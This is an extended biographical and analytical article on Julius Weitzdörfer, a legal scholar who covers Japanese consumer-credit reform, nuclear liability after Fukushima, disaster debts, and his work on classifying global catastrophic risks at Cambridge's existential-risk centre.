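# Julius Weitzdörfer: scholar of Japanese law and researcher on catastrophic risk

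## Education in Germany and East Asia, and a doctorate on Japanese consumer credit

Julius Weitzdörfer (born 1981) is a German scholar of Japanese law who works on nuclear law, disaster law and the governance of extreme risks. He was a research assistant at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law in Hamburg until 2013. From 2013 to 2019 he worked at the University of Cambridge, first as a research fellow at Darwin College and later as an affiliated lecturer and director of studies in law. In 2016 he also joined the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) as a research associate. He was a junior faculty fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School in 2019–2020. Since 1 September 2020 he has been junior professor of East Asian law at the University of Hagen, a German distance-teaching university. A junior professor teaches and researches independently,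 normally on a fixed term, before a full professorship.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The disaster Weitzdörfer has studied most, the Japanese earthquake, tsunami and reactor accident of March 2011, was neither. His link to the study of these risks is his work on the law of extreme events more generally. The University of Cambridge, in *Disaster, Law and Social Justice in Japan*, describes his expertise as the governance of extreme risks through disaster, environmental and nuclear law.

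### Studies and first posts

Weitzdörfer took Japanese studies and journalism in Leipzig and at Waseda University in Tokyo from 2002 to 2005, according to the curriculum vitae in Weitzdörfer (2020), *Verbraucherkreditregulierung in Japan* ("Regulating Consumer Credit in Japan"), the published version of his doctoral thesis. The University of Hagen calls him an alumnus of Waseda, though the curriculum vitae records no degree from there. He worked as an editor at NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, and co-hosted radio and television programmes there, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Julius F. W. Weitzdoerfer*. From 2005 to 2010 he studied law at Bucerius Law School, a private law school in Hamburg, and at Fudan University in Shanghai. He later held doctoral scholarships in Kyoto and Frankfurt, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes in *Julius Weitzdörfer*.

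German lawyers qualify through state examinations rather than a bachelor's and a master's degree. They sit the first at the end of their university studies, and those who want to practise sit a second after about two years of practical training. Weitzdörfer passed the first in 2010. His curriculum vitae does not list the second, which an academic career does not require. The University of Hagen's *Team of the Department of East Asian Law* lists his degrees as LLB, BA, Dipl-Jur, Dr iur and MA (Cantab). He took the LLB, a bachelor of laws, at Bucerius in 2009. "Dipl-Jur" stands for *Diplom-Jurist*, a title that many German universities give to people who have passed the first state examination, and "Dr iur" is the doctorate in law. The BA presumably dates from his Leipzig years. He received the Cambridge MA in 2017, when he was working there. Cambridge confers it without examination on its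 own graduates and on some of its academic staff.

Weitzdörfer was a research assistant in the Japan unit of the Max Planck Institute for Private Law in Hamburg, which belongs to a publicly funded network of German research institutes. Research assistants at the network's law institutes typically divide the week between a doctorate and the institute's own work, such as following new statutes and judgments in a foreign legal system, helping with expert opinions on foreign law and editing publications. Weitzdörfer worked under Harald Baum, who also supervised his thesis, and wrote in its preface that he could not have produced it without his work at the institute. The institute's *Julius Weitzdörfer appointed professor at the University of Hagen* (2020) gives the dates of the post as 2009 to 2013. His own curriculum vitae gives 2010 to 2013 and lists a fellowship at Kyoto University in the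 same period.

The law faculty of the University of Hamburg accepted Weitzdörfer's doctoral thesis in October 2018, and Mohr Siebeck published it in 2020. In the preface, written in autumn 2018, he says that he began his research on organised financial crime in Japan fifteen years earlier, which puts the start in his student days.

### A credit market between two interest caps

The thesis starts from the fact that Japanese banks lent to companies and avoided consumers, because small cash loans had a reputation for usury and rough debt collection. Other firms lent to consumers instead. The larger ones, known as *sarakin*, grew into corporations, and some consumer lenders earned more than banks. Weitzdörfer estimates the market at 200 to 600 billion euros and describes it as barely regulated, with lenders who had political influence and, in some cases, ties to organised crime. Illegal lenders,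 known as *yamikin*, charged far more.

The legal lenders made their money from a mismatch between two laws. A civil statute capped interest at 20, 18 or 15 per cent a year, depending on the size of the loan, and made any interest above the cap void. A criminal statute punished commercial lenders only if they charged more than 29.2 per cent. Japanese lawyers called the range between these limits the grey zone. Lenders could not sue for interest in this range, but a third law let them keep it if the borrower had paid "voluntarily" and the paperwork was in order. On a loan of 500,000 yen, held for a year without repayment, the civil cap allowed 90,000 yen in interest and the criminal ceiling 146,000, a difference of 56,000 yen that the lender could usually keep.

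Many borrowers took out new loans to service old ones. Weitzdörfer traces how this led to over-indebtedness, the loss of social ties and suicide. Some creditors used gangsters to collect, which he attributes partly to how slow or costly it was to enforce debts through the courts. Some lenders also insured their borrowers' lives, so that the insurance paid off the debt if a borrower died by suicide. He devotes a chapter to each of these two practices and says the rules against them were almost unknown outside Japan.

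Before parliament acted, the Supreme Court read the exception for "voluntary" payment more and more narrowly in a series of decisions after the turn of the millennium. It set overpaid interest against the principal or another loan, or ordered the lender to return it. So many borrowers sued that loan cases at one point reached nearly half a million a year. In a review of *Verbraucherkreditregulierung in Japan*, Saenger (2020) highlights the finding that they made up more than half of all civil suits.

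### What the reform changed

Parliament passed the central package in December 2006, almost without opposition. It amended three statutes and came into force in four stages, the last in June 2010. Weitzdörfer counts more than a hundred amendments to credit law and neighbouring fields over two decades, and considers this package the most important. The main changes to interest and lending limits were as follows:

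| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civil cap on yearly interest | 20% below 100,000 yen; 18% from 100,000 to below 1 million yen; 15% from 1 million yen | Unchanged |
| Interest paid above the civil cap | Lender could keep it if payment was "voluntary" and the documents correct | Borrower can always reclaim it |
| Criminal ceiling for commercial lenders | 29.2% | 20% |
| Maximum penalty above that ceiling | 3 years in prison or 3 million yen | 5 years in prison or 10 million yen |
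| Total lending to one person | No fixed share of income | One third of yearly income |

The lower criminal ceiling closed most of the grey zone, and the new right to reclaim closed the rest. The one-third rule limits how much a person may borrow, whatever the interest rate. Someone who earns three million yen a year may owe money lenders no more than one million in total. Home loans, car loans and loans to businesses are exempt.

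To apply the rule, a lender has to know what the customer already owes elsewhere. The reform therefore required lenders to consult credit bureaus with real-time registers, and to ask for proof of income once a loan exceeded 500,000 yen or the customer's combined debts exceeded one million yen. Weitzdörfer points out that a lender who skips the credit check faces up to a year in prison, but the statute sets no criminal penalty for a lender who carries out the check properly, gets a negative result and lends anyway.

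A larger hole was that the one-third rule sat in the statute on money lenders, which does not cover banks.

### Results, and the case against the reform

The number of registered money lenders in Japan fell from 47,504 in 1986 to 1,865 in 2017. Takefuji, once the most profitable consumer lender, sought court protection in 2010 with debts of 433.6 billion yen and about a million creditors, many of them borrowers with refund claims. The share of borrowers with five or more unsecured loans fell from 14.7 per cent in March 2006 to 5.8 per cent in December 2009, and average debt per borrower fell from 1,169,000 to 815,000 yen. Yearly applications for personal bankruptcy fell from more than 240,000 in 2003 to about 100,000.

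Weitzdörfer credits the new credit law with these gains but concedes that its effects are hard to separate from those of the court rulings. This problem is more serious than he allows, because the one-third limit did not bind lenders until June 2010, after the fall in multiple borrowing that he cites as its quick effect. Refunds and lenders tightening their terms in advance are more likely causes of that fall. Suicides that the police linked to multiple debts fell from 1,973 in 2007 to a little over 800 in 2012, and he supposes that better protection of borrowers and guarantors helped prevent many thousands of deaths. The timing fits, but he has no comparison group to rule out other causes.

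Opponents had predicted that lenders would turn away risky customers if they could not charge for the risk. Small businesses and household spending would then suffer, and the rejected customers would go to illegal lenders. Mark Ramseyer, an American scholar of Japanese law, similarly argued that judges who ordered refunds looked only at the borrower before them and removed the incentive to lend to poor people at all. One economist calculated that the lower interest ceiling and the lending limit had each cut yearly growth on the northern island of Hokkaido by about a quarter of a percentage point.

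Weitzdörfer reads the statute as intended primarily to protect borrowers, with growth a secondary concern. He adds that even if the Hokkaido estimate were right, someone would still have to decide whether ending mass over-indebtedness was worth losing half a point of growth. He also distrusts some of the critics' research, because consumer lenders had secretly paid more than half a million euros to an institute linked to Waseda University that produced much of it. The payments are grounds for suspicion but do not refute the research, and he does not rest his case on them.

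His better evidence dates from after the reform. Six months after it took full effect, Japan's financial regulator found that 15 per cent of people who had sought a loan got none, and that 30 per cent did not get the amount they wanted. Among those refused, 24 per cent turned to friends or family, 12 per cent used a bank's card loan, and 0.3 per cent admitted going to an illegal lender. Weitzdörfer doubts how far a survey about illegal borrowing can be trusted, but police figures were consistent with it, showing a 90 per cent fall in victims of illegal lending over the ten years to 2012. The Max Planck Institute for Private Law, in *Consumer credit reform in Japan* (2020), summarises his finding that there had so far been neither a catastrophic credit crunch nor a ballooning black market.

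He attributes the failure of the predictions mainly to the banks, which bought or allied themselves with the surviving consumer lenders and moved into a market they had once avoided. New consumer loans from domestic banks rose from 825 billion yen in 2010 to 1,445 billion in 2016. Near-zero interest rates made this lending profitable even under the lower caps, and the one-third limit did not apply to it. The reform avoided the predicted credit crunch partly because of these two conditions, which could change. Weitzdörfer sees the irony and ends by describing a milder return of the problem: banks were issuing card loans within half an hour, personal bankruptcies had begun to rise again, and in 2018 the banking association voluntarily stopped same-day approval.

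In the thesis, Weitzdörfer also disputes a long-debated view, held by many Western scholars, that the Japanese are reluctant to assert their rights in court. He thinks the loan cases are evidence against it, since borrowers sued in large numbers and lenders had pursued their claims aggressively, often outside the law. In a review with almost no criticism, Saenger, a professor of private law at Münster, praised the combination of law, economics and sociology and called the book a great success.

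### Fukushima during the thesis

This work did not address nuclear liability, and the thesis mentions the reactor accident only briefly. Its closing chapter lists the damages claims and injunction suits that followed Fukushima among several recent signs of a growing willingness to litigate. It discusses the wider disaster of March 2011 for a few pages, because the government briefly relaxed the one-third limit for survivors who needed new loans while still paying for homes the tsunami had destroyed. Weitzdörfer doubted that more consumer credit would help people already hopelessly in debt, and the government withdrew the exemption a year later.

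In the University of Hagen's profile *From Harvard to Hagen*, Weitzdörfer says he came to nuclear law "by accident" when the Fukushima reactors failed while he was working on financial crime and consumer credit. The event turned his research towards the law of preventing and managing disasters, and he pursued both subjects for several years. According to a Goethe University Frankfurt profile from his time as a research fellow at Cambridge, he was researching nuclear liability while completing a monograph on financial crimes in Japan.

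## The 2011 study of who pays for Fukushima

Within three months of the Fukushima accident, Weitzdörfer had finished a 55-page article on its legal consequences, separate from his thesis. *Die Haftung für Nuklearschäden nach japanischem Atomrecht* ("Liability for Nuclear Damage under Japanese Nuclear Law", 2011), published in issue 31 of the Journal of Japanese Law, asks who would have to pay the victims, who would actually bear the cost, and how so many people could be paid quickly and fairly. *Liability for Nuclear Damages Under Japanese Law* (2013) is a condensed and updated English version, written for the collection *Asia-Pacific Disaster Management*.

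About 80,000 people had to leave their homes. Farmers could not sell their produce, and fishing and tourism collapsed. Analysts at Bank of America Merrill Lynch thought claims could reach 10 trillion yen, then about 86 billion euros, if the crisis dragged on, which would make this the largest civil damages case in Japanese history. In its press release *Legal study offers first comprehensive overview of liability issues* (2011), the Max Planck Society called the article the first full survey of the problem.

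### The rules of the Compensation Act

The main statute is the Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage of 1961 (the Compensation Act). A committee of nuclear companies, insurers, officials and legal scholars drafted it. Its first article states two aims, protecting victims and promoting nuclear power, which can conflict.

Article 3 makes the operator of a nuclear plant pay for the damage the plant causes, whether or not the operator was at fault, a rule lawyers call strict liability. Claimants still have to show that radiation or contamination caused their loss. The Act sets no upper limit on what the operator owes, which is rare. In a reply in the journal's next issue, *Die Haftung für Nuklearschäden nach japanischem Atomrecht aus internationaler Sicht*, the German nuclear law specialist Norbert Pelzer (2011) named only Germany, Switzerland and Austria as other countries with unlimited liability.

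Under Article 4, victims can sue only the operator, even if a supplier or builder caused the accident, a rule known as the channelling of liability. At Fukushima Daiichi the operator was Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which could recover money from a supplier only if the supplier had caused the damage intentionally or had agreed to such a claim by contract. The rule spares victims from having to find out which company was responsible. It also protects suppliers, though perhaps not abroad. Another scholar, cited in the 2013 chapter, suggested that General Electric, as manufacturer of the plant, could be liable under American law.

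Article 7 requires operators to arrange cover in advance, because an unlimited duty to pay is worth little if the operator has no money. A large power plant needs 120 billion yen of cover per site, up from 5 billion in 1961. Operators normally provide it through two contracts for the same sum. Private insurance covers ordinary accidents. An indemnity agreement with the state covers what the insurers exclude, chiefly damage from earthquakes, tsunamis and volcanic eruptions. The operator pays the state a yearly fee, which politicians set without the risk calculations an insurer would use.

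The operator pays compensation above 120 billion yen from its own assets. If those assets run out, Article 16 allows the government to help, with parliament's approval, but does not oblige it to.

Under the Act's one large exception, the operator owes nothing if an exceptionally grave natural disaster or social unrest caused the damage. The government must then take the "necessary measures" to help victims, but no victim can claim a particular sum.

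### Ten trillion yen in three scenarios

Weitzdörfer arranges these rules into three scenarios. The table applies the scenarios to the estimate of 10 trillion yen and to TEPCO's net assets before the accident, which he gives as 2.5 trillion yen.

| | Ordinary accident | Earthquake or tsunami | Exempt disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.12 trillion yen | Private insurers | State, under the indemnity agreement | No operator liability |
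| Next 2.5 trillion | TEPCO's own assets | TEPCO's own assets | No operator liability |
| Remaining 7.38 trillion | TEPCO owes it but cannot pay; state aid is discretionary | TEPCO owes it but cannot pay; state aid is discretionary | No operator liability |
| Victims' legal position | Claim against TEPCO for the full loss | Claim against TEPCO for the full loss | No claim to a fixed sum from anyone |

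The government treated Fukushima as the second case. The compulsory cover therefore met 1.2 per cent of the estimated damage, and about 7.4 trillion yen had no source of funding. This estimate is optimistic, because TEPCO reported a loss of 1.25 trillion yen, half its earlier net assets, for the business year to 31 March 2011.

In June 2011 the cabinet approved a plan to cover the shortfall. A new fund with about 5 trillion yen, mostly from government bonds, would lend TEPCO whatever it needed to pay victims. TEPCO would cut salaries, sell property and pay back 100 to 200 billion yen a year for 13 years, a total of 1.3 to 2.6 trillion yen, which was far less than the shortfall. The government wanted the other nuclear utilities to contribute and TEPCO's banks to forgive debts, and was considering higher electricity prices.

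Weitzdörfer found no legal basis for making the other utilities and the banks pay. He thought the government might rely on administrative guidance, the Japanese practice of informal official requests, which companies seldom refuse because they can lose contracts or subsidies if they do. The plan also changed who bore the risk, since under the Compensation Act other operators help pay for a competitor's accident only indirectly, through their insurance premiums, and only if no earthquake or tsunami was involved. Later that year, parliament passed legislation giving the fund and the utilities' contributions a legal basis.

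The bank's upper estimate of 10 trillion yen turned out to be close. In December 2023 the Japanese government put total compensation at 9.2 trillion yen. It expected decontamination and storing contaminated soil to cost another 6.2 trillion and dismantling the plant 8 trillion, for a total of 23.4 trillion. Weitzdörfer had already called the compulsory cover of 120 billion yen clearly inadequate in the 2013 chapter.

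The shortfall also matters before an accident. Ramseyer, the critic of the loan judgments, argued that the liability rules encourage cheap and risky reactors because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a higher sea wall would cut the yearly chance of a 10-trillion-yen accident by 0.1 percentage points. The wall would be worth 10 billion yen a year to society, but at most 2.5 billion to the shareholders of a company with 2.5 trillion yen in assets, and less if they expected a state rescue.

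Weitzdörfer did not examine this argument in detail but thought that recent events made it hard to dismiss. He also acknowledged that TEPCO's fate might deter others, since its share price had fallen by 80 per cent and its president had resigned. He was more sceptical of the popular complaint that the nuclear industry had kept its profits and passed its losses to the public, because electricity customers had also gained from cheap nuclear power. The benefit to customers in normal years does not weaken Ramseyer's point, which concerns who pays for a disaster.

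### Was the earthquake an exempt disaster?

If the exception had applied, TEPCO would have owed nothing. No court had interpreted it, because no earlier earthquake in Japan had led to a nuclear accident with claims for damages. The wording, literally an "abnormally massive" natural disaster, sets a strict standard. Sakae Wagatsuma, who had chaired the drafting committee, wrote that it covered only events beyond any possible prediction and at least twice as disastrous as any earthquake or eruption Japan had yet experienced. Another professor gave the example of a Tokyo earthquake three times as violent as the one in 1923. An expert panel in 1998 seems to have had a magnitude of about 8.6 in mind, which the 2011 earthquake, at 9.0, clearly exceeded.

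TEPCO insisted into April 2011 that it qualified for an exemption. The government's chief spokesman had already ruled this out on 25 March, calling it unthinkable in view of the events and "social circumstances". He later added that parliament had warned TEPCO about its poor protection against natural disasters, so the damage could not have surprised the company.

Weitzdörfer agreed that TEPCO should pay but rejected the appeal to social circumstances, which he did not consider a legal argument. He also asked when the exception could ever apply if it did not cover the strongest earthquake ever measured in Japan. He preferred to concede that the earthquake was an exceptional disaster and argue that the damage was instead caused by TEPCO's conduct, such as its delay in cooling the reactors with seawater or in releasing the gas that later exploded. A court could then hold TEPCO liable and keep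 the exception usable for future cases.

This argument is neater than the government's but harder to prove. TEPCO's delays matter only if faster action would have prevented the releases, and in June 2011 nobody could show that. The company's failure to prepare for a large tsunami would have been a safer basis for the argument. Weitzdörfer had the evidence for it, including a documented tsunami on the same coast in 869, but he used it in his discussion of the state's liability.

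Pelzer wanted to abolish the exception. Under strict liability, an operator pays for damage from a cracked reactor regardless of what cracked it, so he thought it arbitrary to excuse the operator because the earthquake was unusually large. He also thought the exception useless in practice, since no operator could survive politically after using it to refuse payment. The two main international conventions on nuclear liability had already dropped natural disasters as an excuse in their revised versions, on the view that operators can protect their plants against them. Pelzer's solution is better for victims, who under the third scenario would depend entirely on the government's goodwill. But the operator may not have the money it would owe, so his solution needs better funding.

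### Settlement outside court

The Fukushima payments were modelled on those made after an accident in September 1999 at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokai-mura, north of Tokyo. Two workers died, about 160 people had to leave their homes for roughly a day, and the authorities told 310,000 people to stay indoors. The operator, JCO, paid 12.68 billion yen to nearly 7,000 claimants in the first year. Under an agreement brokered by the prefecture, JCO provisionally paid almost half the claimed sums within three months, and the parties settled 98 per cent of claims within a year. According to the 2013 chapter, only 11 cases went to court.

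After Fukushima, TEPCO again sent out claim forms and opened advice offices. It first paid 1 million yen to each multi-person household and 750,000 yen to each person living alone. By mid-June 2011 it had paid 50.3 billion yen, almost all of it to about 52,000 households. A government-appointed panel of lawyers, doctors and nuclear scientists issued guidelines on which losses TEPCO should compensate. Victims could still go to court, where the guidelines did not bind judges.

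The guidelines mattered most where proof was difficult. A cancer may appear years after exposure and have several possible causes. Rumours can ruin sales of uncontaminated food, and after Tokai-mura such losses made up most of the money claimed. The courts had decided these cases inconsistently. In 2006 one court awarded damages to a seller of fermented soybeans who had lost customers, but a few months earlier another had refused damages to the owner of land near the plant. The new guidelines made losses from rumours and mental suffering easier to prove, partly by setting fixed amounts.

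They did not cover TEPCO's own employees, who had to claim under labour law and workers' accident insurance, which pays nothing for pain and suffering. Four days after the earthquake, the government raised the emergency radiation limit for workers from 100 to 250 millisieverts. Weitzdörfer expected this to make their claims harder or even impossible, since a dose within the limit might no longer count as an accident at work.

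He thought settlement had clear advantages for the evacuees because it was cheap and brought them money when they most needed it. The courts could not have done the same, because Fukushima prefecture had 157 registered lawyers for 80,000 evacuees, or one for about 510 people. He contrasted the uniform payments with BP's after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, when fishermen with similar losses received very different sums depending on how well they negotiated. He did not think the first payments were generous. One million yen barely covered the cost of moving into a rented flat, and because the money was paid by household, large families received much less per head than single people.

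Weitzdörfer objected that the legal solutions seemed, as he wrote in the article's English abstract, "determined by politics to a considerable extent". The spokesman's statement on the exemption had counted for more than legal arguments, although it is the courts' job to interpret statutes. The government also chose the panel whose guidelines would settle most claims, and critics said that it tended to appoint academics who supported its nuclear policy. He feared that the private negotiations would leave judges few chances to develop the law.

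By 2013 he was more critical. There were more than 1.5 million claimants, and he saw "notable, if not alarming, problems" for the rule of law in Japan. He cited another scholar's complaint that the government, which might itself be liable, was resolving the dispute with guidelines it had drawn up. He also repeated the report that several panel members had earlier received research grants from TEPCO.

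Pelzer was less worried. He thought the Japanese panel could serve as a model for other countries, and cited the German jurist Roman Herzog's remark that nobody would read the liability laws after a major accident, because government and parliament would provide quick help. Herzog's remark is a fair prediction of what governments do, but it does not answer Weitzdörfer's question of who checks the result.

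His fear for the development of the law proved only partly right. Thousands of victims sued, and in March 2022 the Supreme Court let stand judgments ordering TEPCO to pay about 1.4 billion yen to some 3,700 people, more than the guidelines provided. That December, more than ten years after the accident, the panel revised the guidelines to take account of the judgments.

### Could victims also sue the state?

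Weitzdörfer listed several possible failings by the authorities. They had licensed the plant without requiring protection against large tsunamis. They had not ordered improvements after seismologists' warnings reached the government, in 2009 at the latest. In February 2011 they had approved ten more years of operation for reactor 1, which was almost 40 years old, although TEPCO had a record of concealing faults.

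Japan's State Liability Law makes the state pay if an official exercising public power unlawfully harms someone, whether intentionally or through negligence. Weitzdörfer thought most of these conditions could be met. A failure to regulate can count as an exercise of public power, and signs of poor supervision suggested negligence. Unlawfulness was less certain, but in 2004 the Supreme Court had held the state liable for mercury poisoning in the Minamata case, ruling that a failure to use regulatory powers is unlawful if there is no reasonable ground for it.

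The main obstacle to state liability was the channelling of liability to the operator, which could prevent victims from suing the state. However, the State Liability Law gives way only to certain special statutes, and the Compensation Act is probably not one of them because it is private law. But if both laws applied, the state and TEPCO might each owe the full amount, and the state would have to pay everything if TEPCO went bankrupt, which would defeat the purpose of channelling. Weitzdörfer concluded that state liability should probably be rejected. He added that victims did not need it as long as the state kept TEPCO solvent, and that the state could meet its moral share of responsibility by contributing to compensation.

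The last argument is the weakest. Article 16 permits state aid but does not require it, so victims would give up a possible legal claim in return for help that a later government could withdraw.

Pelzer reached the same result more directly, arguing that channelling, as understood in international law, excludes every claim for nuclear damage against anyone but the operator, including claims against a regulator who wrongly granted a licence. He was less sure that channelling has the same effect in Japanese law. The Compensation Act expressly excludes a few other laws, such as the one on product liability, so a reader could infer that the laws it does not mention still apply.

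On 17 June 2022, the Supreme Court ruled by three votes to one that the state was not liable, in four cases brought by about 3,700 people. The state had lost three of the four cases on appeal. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO to prepare for the tsunami implied by an official 2002 forecast, the company would probably have built a sea wall to match. The real tsunami was much larger and would have flooded the plant anyway. The dissenting judge thought that the state should also have required watertight buildings, which would probably have prevented the accident.

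Weitzdörfer had therefore predicted the outcome but not the reason for it. The majority relied on causation, which he had barely discussed in connection with the state, and did not use the channelling rule to bar the claims. The judgment leaves open whether the state would have to pay after an accident that better regulation would clearly have prevented.

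## Cambridge and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2013 to 2019

Weitzdörfer moved from Hamburg to Cambridge in 2013 and held several posts there, some at the same time. He was first a Charles and Katharine Darwin Research Fellow at Darwin College, a junior post for independent research. He later became the college's director of studies in law, overseeing the academic progress of its law students. By March 2016 he was an affiliated lecturer at the Faculty of Law, where he taught European Union environmental and sustainable development law. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists a single period, 2013–2019, for his college and faculty posts. In 2016 he also became a full-time research associate at CSER.

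CSER studies risks that could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. The astronomer Martin Rees co-founded it in 2012. Weitzdörfer joined in 2016, when few universities had such a centre.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported his work at CSER through a larger programme, "Managing Extreme Technological Risk", which concerned technological dangers that could reach a global scale, such as an engineered pathogen. Rees directed Weitzdörfer's project within the programme, "Responsible Innovation and Extreme Technological Risk". Weitzdörfer covered law and governance, focusing on Japan, nuclear energy and the safety of infrastructure, according to *Dr Julius Weitzdörfer*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. Much of this continued his work on Fukushima.

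### Cheap insurance as a hidden subsidy

On 4 and 5 March 2016, a week before the fifth anniversary of the Fukushima nuclear accident, Weitzdörfer brought more than 70 lawyers, diplomats and academics to Darwin College for a workshop on the accident's legal consequences in Japan and its lessons for Europe. The Volkswagen Foundation, CSER and several university bodies paid for the workshop, and the organisers took no money from industry.

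His own talk was called "Nuclear Power, Regulatory Capture, and the Case of Fukushima". Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. As Effinowicz (2016) reports in *Fukushima Five Years On*, Weitzdörfer concentrated on insurance. Japanese operators had to insure only a fraction of what a nuclear disaster would cost, which he described as a hidden subsidy. An operator that does not pay for full cover can sell cheaper electricity and keep higher profits. Because it pays no premiums on the uninsured risk, it also has less reason to invest in safety.

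This went further than his 2011 study, where he doubted the complaint that the industry passed its losses on to the public. By 2016 he was making a similar complaint himself, saying that the rescue of TEPCO had shifted costs to others and made it hard to tell who would end up bearing them.

The insurance argument is sound, but it does not prove capture. Low insurance cover is common in countries with quite different regulators. Michael Faure, a law professor at Maastricht, told the workshop that the sums available under the international liability conventions would cover between 0.1% and 1% of the estimated damage. Governments might have chosen such limits just to make nuclear power affordable, without any pressure from a captured regulator.

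Weitzdörfer found Europe no better prepared. Half of the EU's 28 member states had decided to go forward with nuclear power. The EU as a whole had 17 different combinations of international liability rules, and he saw no substantial change in liability or insurance since Fukushima. The speakers disagreed about the remedy. Evelyne Ameye, a lawyer who advised the European Commission, wanted to loosen the channelling of liability so that operators could recover money from suppliers. She argued that operators of newer reactors depend much more on the designer for safe operation. Lucas Bergkamp, a lawyer in Brussels, thought channelling a minor issue and proposed three layers of cover: private insurance, a mutual pool for damage beyond one insurer's means, and then the state. His proposal comes closer to addressing the problem Weitzdörfer had described, since operators can recover money from a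 supplier only if the supplier can pay.

In his closing remarks, Weitzdörfer objected to the British habit of referring to the "Fukushima episode", as if the crisis were over. He cited Naoto Kan, Japan's prime minister at the time of the accident, who had said that all its institutional causes were present before the tsunami. In his welcome address, Rees mentioned artificial intelligence as one of several technologies that would raise new questions for regulators.

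### Debts on destroyed homes

From 2015 onwards, Weitzdörfer gave talks in Cambridge, Copenhagen, Harvard and Tokyo on a different legal problem left by the tsunami. His 2018 talk at Cambridge's Faculty of Asian and Middle Eastern Studies was titled "Disaster, Law and Social Justice in Japan". He developed the work with S. J. Beard, a philosopher at CSER, and they published it first as a chapter, *Law and Policy Responses to Disaster-Induced Financial Distress* (2019), and then as a short book.

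A mortgage is still owed after the house is destroyed, so people who had lost their homes or businesses needed new loans to rebuild while they still owed money on the old ones. In *Double Debt Disaster* (2021), Weitzdörfer and Beard describe a couple in their sixties who lost their coffee shop in Kamaishi to the tsunami. The couple needed 30 million yen to rebuild, but first had to pay off the loan on the old shop. Many older survivors could not borrow at all because lenders considered them too old.

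Nobody knows exactly how many people were in this position. The press reported 8,000 to 10,000 home loans in default, from which Weitzdörfer and Beard infer that up to 30,000 people were affected. Japan's financial regulator estimated that people and companies hit by the disaster owed about 7.2 billion dollars in total.

The government did more for the lenders than for the borrowers. By the end of March 2012 it had put 191 billion yen into ten regional financial institutions. It also arranged for public bodies to buy bad debts, but only those owed by companies. Japan's bar federation called for debts to be written off. The minister for financial services replied that banks lend out their depositors' money, so a forced write-off would infringe the depositors' property rights.

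### Which victims should the state help?

Weitzdörfer and Beard think the government also had a more respectable reason for caution: almost any help for one group of victims seemed unfair to another.

People whom radiation had forced from their homes could claim compensation from TEPCO, in theory for the full value of the property before contamination. People whose homes the tsunami had swept away had no such claim, even if they lived in the same town. At the 2016 workshop, the sociologist of law Saori Kawazoe had described the resentment this caused in the city of Iwaki, where tsunami survivors lived alongside nuclear evacuees and felt that nobody recognised their losses.

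Insurance divided the tsunami survivors. If the state cancelled the debts of uninsured owners, neighbours who had paid premiums for decades would feel cheated, and fewer people would insure in future. Uninsured owners might even end up better off than before. For example, a family with a house worth 20 million yen and a mortgage of 15 million had 5 million in equity. With a replacement house and a cancelled loan, it would have 20 million. But Japanese earthquake insurance did not cover the full loss, insurers sold it only together with fire insurance, and the mortgage lender could seize the payout. Fishermen and farmers could not easily move to safer ground either.

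Weitzdörfer and Beard consider lenders at least as much to blame as borrowers, because lenders knew that an earthquake could destroy their security and could have insisted on insurance at the borrower's expense. But the regional economy needed working banks, and writing off the loans could have encouraged people to build near the sea again without insurance. A similar conflict arose over companies, whose failure would put people out of work, and over tenants, who received only a quarter as much as homeowners from donations and housing grants although they often needed housing more.

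Weitzdörfer and Beard distinguish three reasons the state may owe people help after a disaster: they are badly off, the state failed to protect them, or it can foresee and prevent further harm. They think the Japanese debate relied too much on the first reason, which led to arguments about who deserved help. Blaming the state did not work well either, because it was hard to show which tsunami victims had suffered from an official failure. They prefer prevention, which they call a "victimless" approach. On this view, if debts will predictably keep people from rebuilding, the government should act to prevent that, just as it builds sea walls against the next wave.

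Their main remedy is compulsory earthquake insurance for at-risk homes with mortgages. They reject requiring it of all homeowners because that would restrict freedom of contract too much. They would also let insurers set premiums by local risk. Under the existing system, the owner of a concrete house on rock paid almost as much as the owner of a wooden cottage on a volcano in the same prefecture. They argue that the state could make future bank rescues depend on whether lenders had insisted on insurance, and that it should keep subsidies for people who could not afford the premiums. After a disaster, it should base relief on what people need to recover rather than on how much they lost, even if poorer people then receive more.

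The insurance duty is the most convincing of these proposals. It covers the loans that caused the trouble, and lenders could check compliance when they grant a mortgage. Local premiums are harder to defend, because they would fall most heavily on coastal families who, as Weitzdörfer and Beard say, have little choice about where to live. Subsidies would protect those families but weaken the incentive to move. The approach also still divides victims into classes, because an official who distributes relief by need has to decide who needs it most, and the neighbour who paid for insurance can still object. Weitzdörfer and Beard expect prevention to cost less than inaction but don't estimate either cost.

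They end by asking what would happen after a much larger disaster, such as a volcanic super-eruption or a major pandemic, when no unaffected part of the country could pay for the rest.

### A classification of global catastrophes

Weitzdörfer is the third of six authors on *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018), which looks at such disasters more systematically. The group presented the paper at CSER's conference on catastrophic risk in 2016, according to CSER's page on it, and published it in the journal *Futures*. Earlier researchers had mostly taken one danger at a time and traced how it might kill a large part of humanity. The paper instead breaks each scenario into three parts.

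"Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks" classifies risks by three components. The first is the critical systems that a disaster would damage, meaning those whose disruption beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems range from the cells and organs of the human body to ecosystems, food supply and health care. The second is the way the damage spreads around the world, since a failed harvest in one region is not a global catastrophe. Dust can travel through the air, a virus can copy itself and travel by plane, and a computer worm can move through digital networks. The third is the failure to prevent or limit the harm, which may lie with individuals, institutions or cooperation between states.

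One of the paper's own examples is the impact of a large asteroid:

| Part of the scheme | Asteroid impact |
|---|---|
| Failure of prevention or mitigation | Humanity lacks the technology to deflect the asteroid |
| Global spread | The impact raises a dust cloud that travels around the world |
| Critical system | The dust blocks sunlight for so long that the global food system fails |

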